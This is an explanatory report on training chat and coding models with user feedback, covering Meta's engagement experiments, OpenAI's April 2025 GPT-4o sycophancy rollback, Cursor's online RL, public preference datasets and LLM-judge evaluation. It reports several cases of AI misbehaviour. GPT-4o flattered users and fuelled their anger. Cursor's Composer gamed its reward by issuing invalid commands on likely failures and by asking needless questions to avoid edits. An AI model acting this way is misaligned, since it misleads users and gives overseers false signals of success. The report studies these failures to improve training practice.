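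Repeated collection mattered because the reward models quickly went out of date. A reward model trained on annotations up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of held-out comparisons from that batch, but on only 57.2% of comparisons from the 18 October batch. On comparisons where annotators had chatted with the model themselves, agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Adding the new batch to the training data restored most of the lost agreement.

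Meta also tested on live users whether training on more recent prompts helps. It trained the same starting model twice with reinforcement learning, once on prompts from the latest model's traffic and once on prompts from older versions' traffic. The newer prompts produced 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score for keeping data close to the current model. However, the test compared sources of prompts rather than on-policy and off-policy data in the usual sense, since the model in training wrote new answers in both runs.

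### What Meta counted as engagement

"Breadth" is the average share of days on which users engaged with the product during the test. "Depth" is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at all. In the paper's notation, with Y equal to 1 if user i engaged on day d and 0 otherwise, and S for a user's total activity:

breadth = average over all users of (days with Y = 1) / (days in the test)

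depth = total of S / number of users with S above 0

In a hypothetical seven-day test with four users, Ana chats every day and sends 70 messages, Ben chats on two days and sends 10, Cara chats once and sends 4, and Dev never opens the product. Breadth, the average share of days on which users chat, is (7/7 + 2/7 + 1/7 + 0)/4, or 36%. Depth, the average number of messages per active user, is 84/3, or 28. If a new model puts Cara off chatting entirely, breadth falls to 32%, but depth rises to 80/2, or 40, because the lightest active user has dropped out of the average. Depth is therefore hard to interpret without breadth, since a model can increase it by losing users. Random assignment doesn't prevent this because the model affects who gets counted.

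Meta usually gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, and measured both for seven days. The lifts below are relative to the current model, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns show how often Meta's reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old version's, on prompts from users and from internal testers.

| Version | Breadth lift, % | Depth lift, % | Reward-model win rate, user prompts | Reward-model win rate, internal prompts |
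|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
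| V14 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight deployed models improved both breadth and depth. Their figures show seven models improving on each measure but only six improving on both, because V8 lost a little breadth and V12 lost depth. Four of those six (V10, V11, V13 and V14) had statistically significant gains on both measures. That is still a good record for changes to a mature product, and V11 and V13 had very large gains in depth.

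Preference tuning doesn't account for all of the gains. V9 added the ability to draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test, about as much as the whole V9 release did. V10 began adding pictures without being asked, and the paper describes this as the main driver of engagement in that version. The later tests also compared whole releases, in which training data, methods and features could all have changed together. The comparisons that held the starting model fixed are more useful to other researchers. In one, replacing an online form of DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that learns from the scores of several answers to each prompt, raised breadth by 1.5%.

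### The failure of V12

V12 looked like the best version yet by reward model score, with its answers scoring higher than V11's on 70.7% of user prompts. On internal prompts, V12's answers scored higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9%.

This is over-optimization outside a laboratory, revealed by users' behaviour rather than another model's scores. The team concluded that V12 had overfitted to the user traffic behind the reward model. They set a rule that reward-model win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and began treating a large gap between results on user prompts and internal prompts as a warning.

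The evidence for the 65% ceiling is thin. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 stayed within the new limits, but V14's win rate on user prompts was 68.1%, and V14 had the largest breadth lift. V11 also exceeded 65% and did well. The gap in win rate between the two kinds of prompt separates success from failure better. It was 27 percentage points for V12, which failed, compared with 11 for V14 and 3 for V11. But a threshold drawn from one failure may not carry over to another product.

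### Why annotators remained the main judges

The CharacterFlywheel team built models to predict several user signals, including thumbs, hearts, written feedback and whether the user continued the chat within ten minutes. It decided not to use any of them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning and kept annotators' preferences as the main reward.

One reason was timing, because users often skipped the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave it later for the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave thumbs-up at the end of conversations, next to words such as "thank you" and "good night", the pattern behind Meta's "bye" problem. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied by activity, so a predictor could get a good score by recognizing romantic role-play without measuring the quality of the answer. A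 user who was already happy with the conversation might also reward a mediocre reply.

The team still gave user signals a smaller role, using predictions of thumbs-up ratings and continued chatting to help rank candidate answers for supervised fine-tuning. The model learned from the selected answers, but it couldn't keep generating new ones to raise the predicted thumbs-up score.

Annotators were also inconsistent. In one experiment, three people judged each pair of answers. Training improved the reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but the improvement almost disappeared when the team tested it against one randomly chosen annotator. Training on one random label per pair worked as well as training only on unanimous pairs. A large set of inconsistent judgements can therefore be good enough for training but fail to show whether the training worked.

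Better labels wouldn't remove every source of bias either. When the team hid emojis from the reward model, the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer during reinforcement learning, because it was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote. Researchers call this tendency to seek approval at the expense of good advice "sycophancy". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

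OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and data freshness. OpenAI believed that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can make training favour flattery over honesty. OpenAI didn't publish its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. A flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.5 points higher on predicted thumbs-up. If thumbs-up has a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer gains 0.15 points and loses 0.2, so training favours the honest answer. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer gains 0.25 points and still loses 0.2, so training favours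 it instead.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave a more definite account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. An experiment that removed only the thumbs reward could settle how much it contributed, but OpenAI reported no such test in its post-mortem.

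The update had passed most of its checks. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and general behaviour looked good, and an A/B test suggested that the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training reward. If training had taught the model to win approval through flattery, higher approval in the test would confirm that the training had worked without showing whether the model's answers were good. Catching the problem required a measure that flattery couldn't raise, and OpenAI's launch checks included no sycophancy evaluation.

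OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's personality found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and that it set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model.

On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A fuller post-mortem on 2 May described the restored version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticized the last couple of updates for sycophancy, and the restored version,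 from late March, was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to let problems with personality, deception or reliability block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes affect how OpenAI decides on launches as well as how it tests models, because the people in charge had heard the testers' warning but gave more weight to the statistics.

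### Coding products

Cursor, a code editor, has a faster process for training on user feedback. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit, and the programmer either accepts or ignores it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025.

Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

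0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor rolled out each new version and collected data on it within about two hours, so users were always judging suggestions from a model very close to the current one.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%. Accepted suggestions per request therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit came from interrupting users less. If users had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and ignore 54 instead of 75.

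In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Cursor could release a new version every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits remained in the code 2.3% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so it is unclear how reliable the two smaller changes are.

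Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool such as a file reader, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Meta's heart-trained models had instead asked fewer questions, and neither company's reward measured whether a question was needed.

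Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than simulated training does, because real users notice when the work isn't done. This is plausible for code, which programmers can run and test. A kept edit is also better evidence of usefulness than a heart, though people keep code with bugs they haven't found. Live signals are only one part of Cursor's training. For the later Composer 2.5, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes further pretraining on code and reinforcement learning in a simulated version of the product.

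### Do engagement and approval mean benefit?

Companies have a reasonable case for using signals from users. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators apply the developer's guidelines, which may not match what ordinary people want. Only the user knows whether advice about a family quarrel fits the family, though a paid annotator can judge whether it sounds sensible. Nie and colleagues add that entertainment and companionship have no correct answer to check against, so users' behaviour may be the best available evidence. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it aimed for "healthy engagement", and that people returning to ChatGPT showed it was useful.

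Satisfied and dependent users would both return, so a count of active days doesn't distinguish them. Approval has a different weakness, because people usually give it before they know how the advice turned out. The two measures can also conflict. Meta's models trained on heart reactions gained approval by ending conversations, while OpenAI's testers complained that HH was too eager to prolong them.

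The best evidence against using approval as a measure of benefit comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, distortion of beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe signs of any of the three problems received thumbs-up more often than average. The team also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave higher scores to answers more likely to cause these problems.

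Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them and said the words weren't really theirs. Any thumbs-up they gave earlier would have counted as a success in the data. Still, the study mostly measured the potential for harm within a conversation, not what happened afterwards, and people who leave feedback may not be typical users. Sharma and colleagues also say that users may genuinely want to defer to the chatbot.

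The risk seems highest in personal conversations. At Meta, relationship support was among the areas where heart training raised reactions most. Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 25% of Claude conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. Training on approval in these areas is likely to reinforce sycophancy that the model already shows. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem, and that small fixes would not fully solve it without deeper changes to how companies develop and train models.

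Heavy use can also be a sign that users are doing badly. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that the use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Such cases can't show how common the problem is or what share of it came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But a company that looked only at average engagement would count many of these people among its most active users.

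Companies could run a better test by randomly assigning people to a model trained with or without user signals, then asking them weeks later how their decisions had turned out and how they were doing. The month-long study shows that a company can follow users for that long. Neither Meta paper reports such an outcome, and Han and colleagues didn't report whether the heart-trained models improved retention, their original reason for choosing hearts.

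Competition makes it harder to wait for that kind of evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and that experts considered it safer, but some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by year-end.

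## What preference data can academic groups obtain?

Without a popular product or the budget for a vendor, academic groups mostly use preference data that others have published. Companies released some of it, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") and NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. PRISM, the source of the South Africa example, records how people in many countries rated different models' answers. UltraFeedback uses GPT-4 in place of human judges. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are logs of real conversations with chatbots, and Arena has released samples of its visitors' votes.

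| Dataset | Released | Size | Who judged | Whose answers | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 170,000 pairs | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's early models | MIT |
| PRISM | 2024 | About 8,000 conversations | 1,500 people in 75 countries | 21 models | CC BY for people's text, CC BY-NC for models' answers |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 pairs | Paid annotators | Mostly NVIDIA's models | CC BY |
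| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 paid annotators | 17 models | CC BY |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 64,000 prompts, four answers each | GPT-4 | 17 models | MIT |
| Arena votes | From 2023 | Samples of about 33,000 to 140,000 votes | Arena's visitors | Many commercial and open models | Varies, and providers' terms may cover the answers |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 2023 | 1 million conversations | Nobody | 25 models | Custom agreement |
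| WildChat | 2024 | 1.04 million conversations | Nobody | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 | ODC-BY, originally Ai2's own licence |

MIT, CC BY and ODC-BY allow commercial use, while CC BY-NC forbids it. The two chat logs contain no explicit judgements, so researchers have to infer what users thought of the answers.

### Human judgements

HH-RLHF is the oldest dataset in the table. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) compares nine public preference datasets and rates HH-RLHF poor on quality and diversity, because the answers came from a few weak models and the crowdworkers had little supervision. The paper introduces a rival dataset, which may have biased the comparison, but its complaint about weak models is hard to dispute.

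PRISM is much smaller, but it records participants' backgrounds. Liu and colleagues point out in their statistical survey that this lets researchers study disagreement between groups instead of treating it as noise. PRISM's 1,500 participants average only 20 per country, which is too few for most national comparisons.

HelpSteer3-Preference is the closest public equivalent to what a company buys. NVIDIA took the prompts from WildChat and from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered. Two models, drawn from 17 that were popular in August 2024, answered each prompt. Annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote a sentence or two explaining why. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code.

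Three to five people judged each pair. NVIDIA kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the pair if those were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average. If five annotators gave 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, NVIDIA would keep 2, 2 and 1 and label the pair 2, meaning that the second answer is better. The label doesn't show that two of the five preferred the first answer.

The same filtering makes the annotators look more consistent than they were. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They attribute this partly to the filtering, which removes much of the disagreement that kappa would otherwise measure.

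The choice of vendor may also have affected the ratings. Scale AI's annotators, who judged everything except the multilingual pairs, usually rated one answer as clearly better. Annotators from a second vendor, Translated, judged the multilingual pairs and expressed clear preferences less often. But the multilingual prompts were older and probably easier, so the models' answers may simply have been closer in quality.

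HelpSteer3-Preference casts doubt on Lambert's 2026 claim that no open model has fully open human preference data and methods. NVIDIA published the judgements, the annotators' guidelines, the recruitment rules and the filtering steps, and it trained models on the result. In his lecture slides, Lambert writes more cautiously that "very few" open models ship such data, and he names the HelpSteer datasets behind NVIDIA's open Nemotron models as the best examples. Open Assistant, a volunteer project, is an earlier exception, having released its rankings, its collection methods and models built with them in 2023.

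So "no" is too strong an answer for past models. It is easier to defend for current models if "fully open" means that every human judgement used in training is public, because a developer that publishes one dataset may have used others.

### AI feedback and automatic pairs

UltraFeedback made preference data cheap enough for almost any laboratory. Its prompts came from existing datasets, and four models answered each one. GPT-4 scored every answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Lambert explains that developers turn such scores into preference pairs by taking the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picking one of the others at random as the rejected one.

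If the four answers average 4.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0, the 4.5 is always the chosen answer. The rejected answer is equally likely to be any of the other three, from the 4.0, which is nearly as good, to the 2.0, which is far worse. The standard DPO loss ignores the size of the gap, so it treats these pairs alike.

Wang and colleagues object that a dataset of this kind can't be better than its judge. GPT-4 picked the right answer 86% of the time on RewardBench, a test for reward models, which is well below the scores of the best reward models trained on human judgements. It also tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Wang and colleagues consider RewardBench flawed, though, so the 86% figure may not be fully reliable.

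The method used to build the dataset may be more useful than the dataset itself. A group can include its own current model among the four and have a judge score the new answers, which produces on-policy data for the cost of some computing and API calls. None of the human datasets in the table can be updated that cheaply.

Researchers can build some preference pairs without a judge. In mathematics, a correct solution can be the chosen answer and an incorrect one the rejected answer. For instructions that a program can check, Lambert describes prompting a model twice, once with a constraint such as "respond in all lowercase" and once without it. The answer that follows the constraint becomes the chosen one, and the training prompt includes the constraint. He reports that such pairs can work better than pairs based on judgements of general quality, but only in these narrow areas.

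### WildChat's bargain with users

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented case of an academic group collecting conversations through its own chatbots. The group put two chatbots on Hugging Face in April 2023, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Anyone could use them for free and without an account if they agreed to share their conversations.

The team asked for consent twice. An opening screen explained what data the team would collect and how it might use, share and keep them. A pop-up then asked users to agree to publication. Anyone who refused either request couldn't use the chatbot. This process sought consent more explicitly than consumer products do when their settings allow training on user data by default. But free access to GPT-4 was a strong incentive to agree in 2023.

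By May 2024, the team had published 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, in 68 languages. The conversations contain 2.64 million exchanges, or about 6,800 a day over almost 13 months. The dataset is impressive, but the daily traffic is very low, lower than that of the hypothetical research demo that would need 27 years to collect as many hearts as Meta did.

Even this traffic was expensive. The team suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for budget reasons.

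The visitors were also unusual. Links to the chatbots circulated on Reddit, and the team suspected that anonymity attracted people with requests they wouldn't make on a site that required registration. At least one of two automatic filters flagged more than 10% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% involved help with writing and only 7% coding, although the team had expected many programmers because Hugging Face is a site for developers. *WildVis* (2024), which introduced a tool for exploring chat logs, found a cluster of WildChat conversations devoted to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

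A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends the collection to July 2025 and is larger but harder to trust. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity.

### Learning from what users type next

WildChat users who dislike an answer often say so in their next message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the messages in WildChat. About 27% of user messages were renewed attempts that contained some feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Written complaints are therefore hundreds of times as common as hearts on Meta AI, and they show what was wrong with the answer.

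It is difficult to use conversations with users to improve a model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) of New York University first tested whether a model could find the feedback in them. They gave GPT-4o-mini whole conversations and compared its answers with labels the team had assigned by hand. The model found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

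They then took prompts whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones. In one version, it saw only the prompt. In the other, it also saw the original answer and the user's complaint. The team fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short handwritten questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

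| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised to meet the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model. Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the hard ones, where Vicuna ended up below its starting score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

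Training on users' praise was also risky. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the prompts that led to positive feedback were attempts to get around a model's safety training, and the users were encouraging the model to continue. The team also tried KTO, a method related to DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each answer. Using it to reward praised answers and penalize criticized ones made Vicuna slightly worse on WildBench.

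Jin and colleagues, at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, got better results with preference pairs. They kept WildChat's user messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model they were training. When a user had given feedback, Llama used it to revise its own answer, and the revision became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. The team added a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from earlier conversations, and trained with DPO. The answers are therefore close to on-policy data, but the users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, and Llama's replacements may not have had the same faults.

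On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose from 20.9% to 35.2%, but a control in which Llama rewrote its answers without seeing the feedback reached 34.7%, so the users' comments contributed about half a point. The comments mattered more on a test the team built from later WildChat conversations, whose judge also considered each user's tastes. The win rate on that test was 52.0% with feedback and 46.3% without. Ten people who judged 50 answers each preferred the trained model to the original Llama 73% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the control, so their votes don't measure the effect of the feedback.

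The method also relied heavily on filtering. It gained 23.4 points on the test of users' tastes when a reward model discarded poor revisions and low-quality prompts, but only 2.5 points without that filter. The reward model was trained on existing preference judgements, so the chat logs supplemented those judgements rather than replacing them.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid reward models and preference pairs altogether. They compare how likely the model finds each word of an answer before and after it has read the user's next message:

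A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, earlier words) / π(y_i | x, earlier words) ]

Here x is the conversation so far, y_i is the i-th token (a word or part of a word) and o is the user's follow-up. Training makes a token more likely in future if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. If the complaint cut the probability of "water" from 0.6 to 0.1 (invented numbers), A_i would be log(1/6), or −1.8, and training would discourage the unwanted explanation without penalizing the "YES".

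The team trained four small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Most gains were modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and by 0.8 to 2.5 points on the other four tests. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on a set of hard prompts. The derivation assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the WildChat answers, so the team had to use an approximation. A group with its own live chatbot could apply the method as intended.

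In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend published the most direct reply to the New York University team, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that the feedback is useful and that automatic judges fail to detect the benefit. They had two models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of revisions that fixed the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for the smaller Qwen3-8B.

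They then looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other revision didn't. When a stronger Gemini model judged which answer was better, it picked the fixed one 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 54% of the time for Qwen's. The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but it is a poor result when only one answer solves the problem.

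This evidence is weaker for real conversations. Another model judged whether each revision had fixed the complaint, and people agreed with it closely on answers where the team had planted known errors (kappa 0.81) but much less on real conversations (kappa 0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised individual answers and didn't train a model on the results, so they show that feedback contains useful information but not that training on it produces a better model.

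Much of the disagreement depends on what the judge knows. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, a vegan recipe satisfies that user, but a judge who sees only the first request has no reason to prefer it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to remove such personal wishes, and a model classed only 48% of the feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest could help a chatbot that remembers its users, which a company can build more easily than a university.

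### What the public data leave out

Academic groups most lack current, on-policy data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations with models from 2023 and early 2024, because WildChat was the largest public set of natural conversations. Liu and colleagues in New York rewrote old answers with a newer model partly because they had no logs from newer models. At Meta, a reward model for chat characters lost much of its accuracy on new conversations within a month, so logs two or three years old are a poor guide to a current model's mistakes.

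Coverage of subjects is also uneven. Jin and colleagues found no open dataset of people working through complex reasoning problems with a chatbot, so they simulated users who pointed out errors in mathematics. *WildVis* found a distinct cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which reflects the site's visitors more than what people in general ask. Many of those visitors came to Arena to test models, and their prompts tend to be shorter and odder than those of people with a task to finish.

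Public chat logs contain almost no data on outcomes. A company can see whether a user came back the next week, while a public log shows at best that the same internet address did. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed 677,000 conversations from WildChat-4.8M, and the remaining 2.5 million came from 1.8 million addresses, an average of 1.4 conversations each. These addresses don't correspond exactly to people, because some people use several and others share one. LMSYS-Chat-1M has even less information about its users, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). WildChat's users also chose between two chatbots instead of being randomly assigned to one, so a difference in how long they stayed might come from differences between the users rather than the models.

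Privacy limits what researchers can publish even when users consent. The WildChat team removed names, phone numbers and similar details with automatic tools, replaced IP addresses with codes, and sent each release through Ai2's legal team. The codes let researchers follow a user over time, but they also link everything that user wrote. University researchers usually need an ethics board's approval as well. Company logs often can't be released at all. This was true of the Microsoft Bing Copilot conversations used in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, which repeated its analyses on WildChat so that others could check them.

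A dataset's licence doesn't settle what people may do with the answers in it. Wang and colleagues warn that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of datasets judged by GPT-4. NVIDIA replaced every ChatGPT answer in its source conversations, including earlier turns that served only as context. It also signed a contract with Mistral to publish answers from two of Mistral's models. Jin and colleagues also discarded ChatGPT's answers to avoid training Llama on them. Replacing the answers is legally safer, but it separates users' reactions from the text they were reacting to.

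### Ways to widen access

Researchers could ask users to donate their chat histories. ChatGPT users can already export their conversations, and ShareLM, the collection that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used, has a browser extension for contributing chats. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users took part, researchers would have chats from 12,000 people, eight times as many as in PRISM. The donated chats would cover recent models and realistic tasks, and researchers could survey donors about how things turned out.

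People who donated their chats would be volunteers with an interest in research, and they would probably hold back their most private conversations, where sycophancy matters most. Their chats would also mention friends, patients and colleagues who never agreed to have their information shared. The answers would still come from a company's model and be subject to any restrictions in its terms.

A shared chatbot would address the on-policy problem. Several universities could pool their money to serve their own open models to the public, randomly assigning visitors to them. They would get judgements of current answers, with users' consent and without being bound by another provider's terms. Traffic like WildChat's would be far too light for tests based on hearts, but a test of a common signal, such as whether users continue the chat, might take only a few days.

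The main objection to a university running its own chatbot is that few people would use it. WildChat attracted visitors by offering free access to GPT-4 when that was hard to find. A university's 8-billion-parameter model would have to compete with much better free products, so its users might be even less typical than WildChat's. Somebody would also have to pay for the computing, moderate abuse and keep automated traffic out of the data. Arena attracted visitors by letting them compare the newest commercial models, but access to its data is itself disputed.

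Companies could instead let vetted researchers work with their data inside a secure system and take out only aggregate results. Of these options, only this one offers outcomes at the scale of a real product. OpenAI's work with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology shows that such partnerships are possible. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers access to some data from very large platforms and search engines, but this access is meant for studying risks to society, not for supplying training data.

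Users who accepted a chatbot's terms may not expect outside academics to read their conversations, and removing names wouldn't fully protect them. If the company chooses the researchers and approves their questions, it can avoid questions that might embarrass it. Other groups couldn't repeat the analysis without the same access. A reward model trained on the conversations inside the system might be useful to everyone, but releasing it could expose private fragments of them.

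The shared chatbot looks like the best investment for preference tuning, because only it would collect people's judgements of answers from an academic group's own current model. Vetted access would be more useful for finding out whether engagement or approval correlates with lasting benefit, which a small research chatbot could hardly show.

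## How do academic papers measure success?

Most academic groups can't run A/B tests on live users, so they typically use another language model, called an LLM judge, to compare a tuned model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The main result is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the tuned model's answer.

### One comparison, step by step

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe how they built the Arena-Hard benchmark at the University of California, Berkeley. They began with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Arena and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as being specific or needing expert knowledge. Prompts about game development scored high, while those about flirtatious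 texting scored low. The team kept 500 prompts, two from each of 250 high-scoring topics.

The tuned model answers all 500 Arena-Hard prompts. The baseline is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which has answered the same prompts. Every model tested on Arena-Hard is measured against this same baseline, so scores can be compared across models.

GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. It is instructed to write its own answer to the prompt, then read the two answers and rate its preference on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B. It judges each pair again with the answers in the opposite order, because LLM judges often favour whichever answer comes first. Each model therefore receives 1,000 judgements.

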